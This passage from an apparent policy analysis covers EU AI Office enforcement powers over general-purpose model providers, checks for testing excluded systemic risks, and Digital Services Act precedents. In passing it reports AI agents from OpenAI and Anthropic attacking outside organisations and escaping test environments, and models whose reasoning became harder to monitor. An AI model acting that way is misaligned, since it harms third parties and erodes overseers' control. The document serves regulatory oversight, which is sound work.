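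The AI Office would probably ask this informally at first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an FAQ entry, describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office held such dialogues throughout the year before it could enforce the rules, and expected to intensify them afterwards.

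Dialogue suits disputes about the choice of risks, because the legal definition is unclear and a provider can often supply a missing explanation in a few days. But the provider does not have to answer. Article 101 penalises misleading replies to formal requests but does not mention informal conversations, so an evasive answer in one would probably not lead to a fine by itself.

### How the AI Office can find out about an omission

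If the Model Report does not mention an exclusion, other people can still bring it to the AI Office's attention.

The Scientific Panel is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. It can send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority must approve the alert, which must include the relevant facts and a justification. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, after informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board. A provider that excluded the risk described in an alert should expect to defend that decision, although the alert does not establish that the risk is systemic.

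The Panel can also ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information. Only a third of the Panel's members need to authorise this, or 20 experts if all seats are filled. The Panel must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office may refuse.

Companies that build products on a model can complain under Article 89(2). A recruitment company, for instance, might complain about a bias that the model's provider dismissed. Complainants must give reasons and cannot remain anonymous, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. These requirements may deter companies that depend on the provider for their business. A well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for a formal request, according to Mondaq.

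The rejected applicants cannot use this route themselves. Individuals can use the AI Office's general complaints tool, but it excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so it does not cover a model provider's failure to assess a systemic risk.

People who work with or for a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool to report and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. This may be the most useful channel for reporting mistaken exclusions, since an employee who argued against one knows about the decision and where the company recorded it.

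### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55 and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines.

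At this stage, a reviewer can see the whole decision. The AI Office could ask for the list of candidate risks, the test results behind each exclusion, the minutes of the meeting that approved the decision, and any objections. This power comes from the Act, not the Code, so it applies equally to providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta.

The provider probably has some protection against incriminating itself. In *Orkem*, a competition case from 1989, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents, even damaging ones, but may not force a company to admit an infringement. If the same principle applies here, the AI Office can require a provider to disclose its reasons for excluding discrimination but not to concede that the exclusion was unlawful. A record of those reasons made at the time would be an existing document, so the provider could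 not withhold it on this ground.

A provider also cannot refuse a request because the material is secret. Article 78 obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, and to ask only for what they strictly need. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a procedural regulation of July 2026, lets the Commission ask a provider to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a version without them. If the provider does not, the Commission may assume that the documents contain no secrets, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must warn the provider and allow a week for objections before disclosing anything the provider considers confidential.

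A provider should check its answers with the people who did the work. A legal team might write in good faith that "no test indicated a material increase" when a research group had a small study suggesting otherwise. Outside lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for any mistake.

### Evaluating the model

If the documents do not show whether the provider complied, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the Board. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Panel. This second ground allows the AI Office to test for a harm that the provider excluded and never tested for.

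Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, the access can include the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, along with every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. This should help the AI Office avoid the under-elicitation that makes many reassuring results unreliable. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

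The Commission must specify in a decision what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a provider could object if the AI Office demanded a model's weights just to find out how the model answers questions about voting.

The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to carry out the tests. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts between the two over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria.

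An evaluation of how a model behaves does not by itself show that the provider made a bad decision. If new tests find that a model makes users more dependent than an older one does, the provider's decision may still have been reasonable given the evidence it had at the time. The provider would need its record to prove that, and would have to reopen the decision either way.

### Measures and binding commitments

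Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigations if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The article is poorly suited to disputes about risk selection. In the text adopted in 2024, the provision on bringing a provider into compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not to Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission would have to evaluate the model before it could order a provider to repeat its identification of risks. The Commission could still fine the provider for infringing Article 55, or the provider could agree to repeat the identification.

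Agreement seems the more likely outcome. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a structured dialogue normally comes before any such order, and the provider can use it to offer commitments. Article 93(3) allows the Commission to make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The commitments have to concern mitigation, so a promise only to assess discrimination might not qualify. A provider could offer to limit the model's use in automated recruitment until an independent evaluator has tested it, and to assess discrimination in full in the meantime.

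Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general rules on product supervision. The Commission must state its exact grounds and give the provider at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

In urgent cases, the procedural regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. There must be prima facie evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a provider might argue that an implementing regulation cannot create them. The power would rarely matter for an excluded risk, because most such disputes are about harms that build up slowly.

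### What the Commission can fine, and what it must prove

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) sets out. (The fixed sum is the higher one only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.) The Commission can impose it if a provider, intentionally or negligently,

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act, including Article 55;
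- ignores a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- fails to comply with a measure under Article 93; or
- refuses access for an evaluation.

The Commission cannot fine a Signatory solely for skipping a step in Measure 2.1, because breaking the Code is not on this list. It has to show that the provider failed to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks under Article 55(1)(b), and the skipped step would be evidence of that failure. When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, Article 101 also requires it to take account of commitments made under a code of practice.

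The Commission bears the burden of proof, whereas a provider bears it when seeking to leave the systemic-risk class under Article 52(2). To fault a provider for excluding a risk, the Commission would have to prove either that the provider never properly examined the risk or that the risk met the legal definition and the provider should have recognised this. EU courts apply the presumption of innocence in cases about fines, so any remaining doubt counts in the provider's favour.

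In practice, this protection helps a provider with poor records much less. The Commission could cite the lack of any documented analysis as evidence that none took place, and the provider would have little evidence to rebut this. A non-signatory also has to show that its own method was adequate.

The Commission may find it easier to fine a provider for a misleading answer than for a wrong exclusion. In the earlier example of automated sales agents, one of the economists still wanted to include the risk of price-fixing. If the provider told the AI Office that its experts agreed with the exclusion, the answer would be misleading even if the exclusion was correct. The Commission could prove this from the minutes without settling what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means.

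Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can ask to see the file only after it receives these findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. As a rule, only the provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file. The provider generally can't see internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel, so it might never see the discussion that led to an alert about its model.

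The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, this period starts only when the conduct ends, and any action by the Commission in the investigation interrupts the period. Arguably, a failure to assess a risk continues as long as the model is on the market. A provider's decision from 2026 might then still lead to a fine in 2033, and if the provider had deleted its record of the reasons, it could no longer defend them.

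The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its binding commitments, if the provider gave incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### Review by the EU courts

A provider has two months after being notified of a decision to ask the General Court to annul it, and can then appeal the court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision normally remains in force in the meantime, although the court can suspend it.

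How closely the court looks would depend on the question. The meaning of "specific to" in Article 3(65) is a question of law, so the court would decide it independently of the Commission's guidelines and the drafters' statement. A ruling on it could clarify the choice of risks more than any revision of the Code.

EU courts usually leave the Commission some room for judgement on technical questions, such as whether a study shows that a new model makes users more dependent. But in *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusions. By that standard, the Commission, like a provider, could not rely on a badly designed test.

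Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the European Union unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

Providers generally can't bring a separate challenge to preparatory steps, such as preliminary findings. It is less certain whether they could challenge a request for information, because Article 91 requires an answer but doesn't describe the request as a decision.

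### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used these powers in the week of 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives that Monday as the date, while Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, confirmed the first use in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post she published that weekend, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

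Accounts also differ on whether recipients had to reply. According to Mätzler, the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may leave a simple request unanswered, but this applies to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from others and requires the provider to supply the information. The August requests were therefore most likely binding, despite their title. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request before imposing a fine. This second request is optional, since Article 101 does not require a warning before a fine.

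The requests covered safety and copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. The AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Some reports give the figure of 30 for all the requests, which makes the safety questions seem more widespread than Euractiv's account suggests.

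Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received the safety questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not imply that the company receiving it has broken the law.

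### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's contact with OpenAI and Anthropic began informally. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about their agents' attacks on outside organisations before the news became public, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

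By mid-October, the AI Office had apparently moved to formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily supplied documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the recipients. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes her speech as confirming an investigation into the two companies, which goes further than the words Constantin quotes.

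In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report in which a spokesperson listed the questions: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

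No published account of a request mentions a question about how a provider chose its systemic risks or why it left one out. The closest is the question about changes to risk assessment. A full answer to it might include a revised list of risks, but the incidents concern cyber offence and loss of control, which are both specified risks. The extra Article 55 questions in August might have covered the choice of risks, but their wording is not public.

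The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers agents that escaped during a test. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This dispute matters little for the choice of risks, because an incident with an unreleased model can still require an update for a similar model on the market (Measure 7.6).

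### Embedded evaluations

The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluations, which could reveal more about these decisions than testing the model would. In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with access to its models, systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027.

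An embedded evaluator could ask the people who rejected a candidate risk why they did so, and read drafts that never reached the Model Report. The call does not mention this use. Its questions cover which systemic risks suit the method, how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish and on what grounds a provider could redact their findings. The workshop will only gather expert opinion, so providers have no new duty to admit such evaluators.

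### How many people can review these decisions

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). If the class contains 15 providers, the upper end of what the Code's drafters assumed, the safety team has two or three people for each. These staff have to cover evaluations, incidents and security as well as the choice of risks, and a provider may file several Model Reports a year.

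The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an estimate by the policy organisation Pour Demain that supervising general-purpose models will take at least 160 people by 2030. Even with the new posts, staffing would be well short of that number. The Scientific Panel and appointed experts can add technical knowledge, but AI Office staff still have to decide which cases to pursue.

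In a November open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other organisations argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. Exclusions are especially laborious to verify, because a reviewer has to reconstruct a decision about a risk that the provider did not go on to study.

Because it has so few staff, the AI Office is likely to begin with the largest providers and the most visible risks. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the developers of the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. Virkkunen has said that the risks currently lie mainly in cybersecurity, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A provider that excluded discrimination or harm to mental health may therefore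 go years without being asked about it, unless a downstream company, an employee or the Scientific Panel raises the matter first.

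## How to test a provider's decision to leave a risk out

The AI Office has too few people to repeat every provider's analysis, so it needs a quick way to find the exclusions most likely to be wrong. Most of the seven checks below need only documents. A provider's internal auditors can use the checks before release, and outsiders can try some of them on published material, though they will rarely see the decision record.

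| Check | Question | Where to look | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Completeness | Did the provider consider every example in Appendix 1.1 and every harm that its own or similar models have already caused? | Candidate list; serious incident reports; incident databases | An example or a known harm has no entry |
| 2. Timing | Did the provider exclude the risk before it decided to release the model? | Dated minutes; earlier versions of the record; account of the decision to proceed (Measure 7.2(3)) | No date, or a date after the release decision |
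| 3. Legal reasons | Which essential characteristic does the risk lack? | Decision record; Appendix 1.2.1 | The reasons concern cost, safeguards or other laws |
| 4. Evidence | If the model did pose the risk, would the tests have shown it? | Test methods and raw outputs | No estimate of what the tests could miss |
| 5. Consistency | Does the decision fit what the provider says elsewhere? | Reports on its other models; model specification; advertising; policy statements | The provider advertises an ability that it plays down in the record |
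| 6. Peers | Did providers of similar models include the risk? | Other Model Reports (AI Office only); published frameworks | A peer included it, and the record does not explain the difference |
| 7. Reopening | Would anyone notice if a condition for reopening the decision came true? | Stated conditions; monitoring plan | No data source, threshold or responsible person |

### Working through the checks

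To test whether the provider's list of risks is complete, a reviewer should write down the risks they would expect from the model before reading the list, because gaps are harder to notice afterward. The reviewer can also compare the list with the provider's incident reports. Under Measure 9.3, a provider must report to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model was involved in serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, or in an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the provider has reported such an incident but has no matching candidate risk, it needs to explain why.

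The list of risks should also reflect what the provider sells. The European Commission reads several points of Appendix 1.3 as covering a model's autonomy and its use in AI agents, although it calls its views on agents preliminary. A provider that markets its model for agents but lists only harms from conversations has probably missed a relevant risk.

Part of the timing check is looking for facts that are more recent than the decision. For example, a decision dated 1 March cannot rest on a test from 10 March. The Code's Transparency chapter, in Zacherl's edition, requires providers to protect their model documentation from unintended alterations. Measure 10.1 has no such rule for key decisions, but a provider that keeps dated versions can show that it didn't write its reasons after the decision.

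Decisions about a model's development and use also matter, because Measure 4.2 covers them as well as release to customers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after.

CSET (2025) considers the Code's risk tiers an important safeguard, because a provider that has fixed them in advance cannot adjust its tolerance just before a release. The Code has no equivalent safeguard for decisions to exclude a risk. A reviewer should therefore check when the provider decided how small a difference would be too small to matter. A limit chosen after the provider had seen the results does little to justify the exclusion.

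A reviewer can check the legal reasons by writing next to each one which of the three essential characteristics it addresses. A reason that addresses none of them cannot support the exclusion. "The harm would be slow" and "the harm would be reversible" are easy to mistake for legal reasons because Appendix 1.2 lists speed and irreversibility, but only as contributing characteristics. A summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists both alongside spread across the value chain, which is an essential characteristic, so a provider working from that summary could easily reject a risk for the wrong reason. The reviewer should do this check before spending money on evidence, because even an excellent test is no help if the reason it tests is legally irrelevant.

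The value of a clean test result depends on how likely the test was to detect the risk. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance of a material risk at 30%, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect a real risk one time in five, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 26%. If it would detect the risk nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 4%, though the two results may look identical in a report.

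One way to measure how well a test detects a flaw is to run it on a model known to have that flaw. Measure 3.2 mentions "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly in a particular way. To check a discrimination test, a provider could train a copy of its model to prefer male applicants and count how often the test detects the bias. If the test usually misses the bias in the altered copy, a clean result for the real model is very weak evidence that the real model is unbiased.

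The reviewer should also read some raw outputs. Measure 7.3(1)(f) requires the Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Samples from the tests used to justify excluding a risk might show cut-off answers, broken tools or refusals that the testers scored as harmless. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes a more cautious way to score refusals. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. This may overstate the model's abilities, but that is the safer error when a provider wants to exclude a risk.

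The model specification is especially useful for checking consistency. Measure 7.1(4) requires providers to list the topics on which they intend the model to refuse instructions. A provider that tells its model not to identify strangers in photographs has evidently foreseen a threat to privacy, so its list of candidate risks is incomplete if it omits that threat.

Advertising is weaker evidence because companies exaggerate. If a provider promises customers a far more persuasive model but tells the AI Office that persuasion has barely improved, the reviewer should ask it to reconcile the two statements rather than assume the advertisement is right. The reviewer should treat lobbying statements the same way. The Future of Life Institute also advises OpenAI to align its public-policy positions with its stated safety commitments.

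A reviewer learns more from comparing similar providers when they disagree than when they agree. If one of five includes a risk, the other four should be able to say what is different about their models or users. If all five leave it out, they may all have overlooked it. In 2025, CSET cited a finding that fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A provider could therefore have matched most of those firms without reporting any substantive testing.

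METR's comparison of 12 companies' safety policies is a convenient starting point for outsiders. But the policies in its original 2024 study all relied on capability thresholds, so they are a poor guide to risks such as discrimination, which may depend more on how people use a model. The AI Office can compare the Model Reports themselves. It must protect each company's secrets, but it can ask a provider about a risk without revealing which competitor included it.

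Finally, the reviewer should check whether the provider can observe its own conditions for reopening the decision. A condition like "if the risk becomes significant" doesn't help, because the provider would have to repeat the assessment to know whether it had been met. "If more than 50 hospitals use the model" is better, provided that the company can count them. It usually can't if anyone can download the model, so it would need a condition it can observe from outside, such as a pattern of misuse in software repositories or public forums, both of which Measure 3.5 suggests monitoring. The reviewer should also check whether any condition has already been met.

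### Common failures

Suppose the Model Report for version 3 of an invented company's model contains this entry:

> *Privacy is not a systemic risk from this model.* In 5,000 test prompts, version 2 revealed personal data from its training set three times. An older, weaker model did so four times, so there is no significant difference. The model also refuses requests for personal data.

The entry gives figures and a comparison, so it may seem sound, but it contains four common mistakes.

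The company has defined privacy so narrowly that it has left out most of the risk. It tested only whether the model leaks training data. A capable model might also work out who wrote an anonymous post from its style, or where someone lives from the view through a window, and these abilities seem more likely to improve at the frontier. A reviewer can expose this mistake by restating the conclusion in the wording of Appendix 1.1, because a test that might support "this model rarely leaks training data" cannot support "this model poses no systemic risk to privacy".

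A provider that cites refusals as a reason to leave a risk out is counting a safeguard before establishing whether the risk exists. A reviewer can check for this by crossing out every sentence about refusals, filters and usage rules, then seeing whether the rest still supports the decision. Providers can assess risks without counting safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI with assessing risks on models before it applied mitigations.

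The two leak rates could differ substantially even though the test found no significant difference. With only three leaks against four, an exact 95% interval for the ratio of the rates runs from about 0.11 to 4.4, so the newer model might leak anywhere from a ninth as often as the older one to more than four times as often. As in the earlier mental-health example, the company would have to show that the whole interval lies within a limit it had set in advance.

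Finally, the figures are for version 2, so the company has probably copied the entry from an earlier report. It could keep the old text if it had checked that version 3 behaves the same way, but it should say that it checked. A reviewer can quickly find repeated passages with software that compares documents, then look in them for old version numbers, dates and user counts, and ask who confirmed that the reasoning still held.

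Commitment 7 allows a provider to cover several models in one Model Report if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. A provider that does this should say which models each exclusion covers, because an exclusion that is right for a small text model may be wrong for a larger one that can browse the web.

A provider can also fail by listing every imaginable risk without setting priorities. If each risk gets the same paragraph, the same "moderate" score and much the same tests, the AI Office cannot tell which ones the provider considers serious. Giving equal attention to a mass poisoning and an occasional rude answer also ignores the proportionality principle in recital (c). A reviewer can ask which risks the provider would study first if it had one more month for testing. A provider that has thought about its list should be able to answer quickly.

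### Procedural and substantive review

A reviewer can ask whether the provider followed a proper process and gave reasons, or whether its decision to leave the risk out was right. The checks on timing, legal reasons and reopening conditions mainly address the first question, while the evidence check mainly addresses the second. The other three checks require only documents, but a reviewer may also find through them that the decision was wrong, for instance when the provider's own advertising contradicts it.

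Procedural review is good at catching risks that nobody considered, reasons written after the fact and use of the wrong legal test. It is fairly cheap, and a reviewer can do it without access to the model. But it can miss a well-documented mistake. A provider might consult the right experts, record their dissent and apply the legal definition correctly, yet still rely on a test that could not detect the harm. The provider may also learn to produce records that pass review.

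Substantive review can catch such a mistake because the reviewer examines the test closely or runs a better one, but it takes much more time than procedural review. Suppose providers release ten models a year and reject 20 serious candidate risks for each, or 200 in total. If one tester spent 20 business days (the Code's usual minimum for an evaluation) on each exclusion, the work would take 4,000 days. That is about 18 people working for a year, nearly half of the AI Office's safety team. A procedural review that took half a day per exclusion would take 100 days.

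The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a similar limit in a US proposal for mandatory government evaluations before release. The evaluating agency could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as effective as the agency's capacity allowed. In the EU, a provider does not need advance approval of its list of risks, so a substantive review will often come after people have started using the model.

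The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, recommends evaluating models in tiers, reserving the more rigorous and costly tests for models that reach a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. The same approach would suit exclusions. The AI Office could review the procedure behind every serious exclusion, and test the substance of the decision where the possible harm is severe, the call was close or the record failed an earlier check.

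It should also test a few exclusions at random, including some with excellent records, because otherwise it would never learn how often well-documented exclusions are wrong. If 10% of exclusions were wrong, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 65% of the time. A sample that small would not measure the error rate precisely, but providers would know that even their well-documented exclusions could be tested.

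Embedded evaluators could help with both kinds of review. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs. Such teams would need to be independent enough to disagree with the lab.

A review of the provider's process and a review of its decision can reach different results. If a sound process led to the wrong decision, the provider should reopen the decision, but it has a good defence against a claim of negligence. A poor process is a problem even when the decision was right, because the same process may miss the next risk.

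### The objection that this only produces paperwork

Providers could fairly object that requiring reasons for every exclusion would produce files that nobody reads. Lawyers would write standard paragraphs, and safety researchers would spend their time approving them. A provider might also list risks defensively, because the AI Office is more likely to criticise it for omitting a risk than for including an unnecessary one. The Code does not expressly require providers to explain each exclusion, so a regulator that insisted on full explanations would be adding a requirement.

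Writing the reasons need not take long. Suppose a provider rejects 100 candidate risks, of which 95 need a sentence or two and five are serious. At five minutes for each easy case and a day for each serious one, the writing takes about six working days, while evaluating one systemic risk usually takes 20. Shared documentation of the kind Christoph proposes could reduce the work further.

The stronger part of the objection is that providers may include too many risks to protect themselves. A long list of candidates does little harm if the provider groups the trivial ones, but accepting too many risks as systemic is more damaging. Each systemic risk needs a full assessment, so a provider that took this duty seriously would have good reason to be selective. If a provider instead expected the AI Office to accept thin assessments, including every risk would become its easiest defence, and might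 also take testers away from the gravest risks.

The AI Office can reduce this incentive by criticising a poor assessment of an included risk as firmly as it criticises a poor reason for excluding one. It should also accept a short reason when that is enough, because the objection will prove correct if reviewers reward length.

### A public taxonomy of choices

In Tech Policy Press on 2 November 2026, Martino Lena proposed a different way to make providers' choices visible. Under the next revision of the Code, the AI Office would maintain a public list of the steps at which providers must make value-laden choices about safety. The list could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Providers would locate each decision on the list and state the principles behind it. The AI Office would determine where providers must justify their choices,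 but not which choices they should make or what counts as a good justification.

Martino Lena wants a taxonomy of the judgements that providers make about systemic risks and about safety in general, so that the AI Office can see where companies agree and which of them are consistent outliers. This differs from the taxonomy of the risks themselves, which codes of practice should help to establish under recital 116 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 116*.

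One of her examples is OpenAI's scoring of refusals, a seemingly technical decision in which OpenAI had to choose between the risk of overstating Astra's abilities and the risk of missing one. Another comes from the same system card, in which OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. In her third example, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed a few days later to embedded outside evaluators.

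The proposal would fill a gap for excluded risks. If the taxonomy had an entry for rejected risks, the AI Office would no longer have to guess whether a provider had considered discrimination. The peer check would also be much easier, because the AI Office could compare answers to the same question instead of searching reports with different structures.

The proposal only partly answers the paperwork objection. A fixed list of steps tells providers where to give reasons, so they need not defend every minor choice. But Martino Lena writes that a model's safety profile depends on dozens of such decisions, and providers would likely fill dozens of standard fields with boilerplate. Her Anthropic example, about access for outside testers, also shows how far the list could grow. Such access is important, but a taxonomy that covered every corporate decision with some effect on safety would create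 the burden that providers fear.

Comparing providers might also make over-listing worse. A provider that knows the AI Office looks for outliers may include a risk because its competitors do, or drop one because they have. Either way, providers' lists would differ less, which would make comparing them less useful. The AI Office could limit this effect by asking a provider about an unusual choice rather than counting it against them.

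The taxonomy would mainly help with procedural review. A provider could classify its decision correctly, explain its principles and still have relied on a test that would have missed the harm. Whether a new model leaks more personal data than an old one is a factual question that a better test can answer. Some choices, however, depend on what "harmful" or "good evaluation" means, and as Martino Lena argues, better science alone cannot settle that.

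Excluding a risk involves narrower value judgements, such as how large an increase in harm has to be before it matters. A provider may hide that judgement in a statistical test by choosing a limit of two percentage points without saying why. Before the next revision of the Code, the AI Office could try out the taxonomy on such choices by inviting providers to state, for each serious exclusion, which limit they chose, who chose it and how many people could be harmed by an increase within that limit.

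## How other laws review companies' risk assessments

Other regulators have reviewed companies' risk assessments for longer than the AI Office has. The closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Commission also enforces. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year (Article 34), pay for an independent audit (Article 37) and publish reports on both (Article 42).

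### Four fixed categories

Article 34 lists the categories of risk that every large platform must assess:

- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being.

Under the DSA, a platform cannot drop a category of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues point out that a systemic risk under the DSA need not be specific to the most advanced services or affect the Union market, so a platform cannot exclude a risk on either ground, as an AI provider can. For example, it cannot dismiss discrimination by arguing that smaller rivals have the same problem. It still decides which risks to examine within each category.

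*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) examined social media platforms' reports from the first two rounds. The platforms always started from the four categories, and the only notable addition was Meta's category for deceptive and misleading behaviour. Very few defined systemic risk. Because the list was fixed, every platform covered the same categories, but most seem to have treated the list as complete, much as AI companies' public frameworks cover only the Code's four specified risks.

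Omissions within a category are harder to see. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. None of their reports dealt with all the rights in the EU Charter, although each was more than 100 pages long. TikTok named the five rights it considered most relevant without explaining how it chose them, then rated the whole category "medium". YouTube said it had checked its risks against every article of the Charter but did not publish the details. ECNL, a civil society organisation, judged the reports against its own recommendations, some of which go further than the DSA. Even so, readers cannot tell whether a platform considered a missing right and rejected it.

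According to Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), platforms in the second round of risk assessments mainly blamed "bad actors" for risks to elections and public debate, and rarely examined how their own recommender systems might cause harm. An AI provider could make the same mistake by treating every risk as misuse and overlooking the model's own propensities, such as bias.

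### What publication makes possible

Because the reports are public, outsiders can compare them with a company's other statements. ECNL found that in the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 moderation decisions after 483,750 user complaints, or about 51%. TikTok reversed about 43% of the decisions that users appealed, while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. TikTok's two figures can both be true, since users mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. But neither company discussed the reversals in its risk assessment.

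Comparing platforms is harder because they rate severity differently. Watolla found that Google used no rating scale, Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that the regulators had given no guidance on method. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok, Bing and several others had also changed how they scored risks by the 2026 round. These changes made it difficult to compare even a single platform's assessments across rounds.

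Platforms commonly rate each risk before and after safeguards, a practice that would also be useful for AI models. Facebook, for example, rated child sexual abuse material at level 5 before safeguards and level 2 after them. Readers can therefore see that Facebook kept the risk on its list even though it believes its safeguards work.

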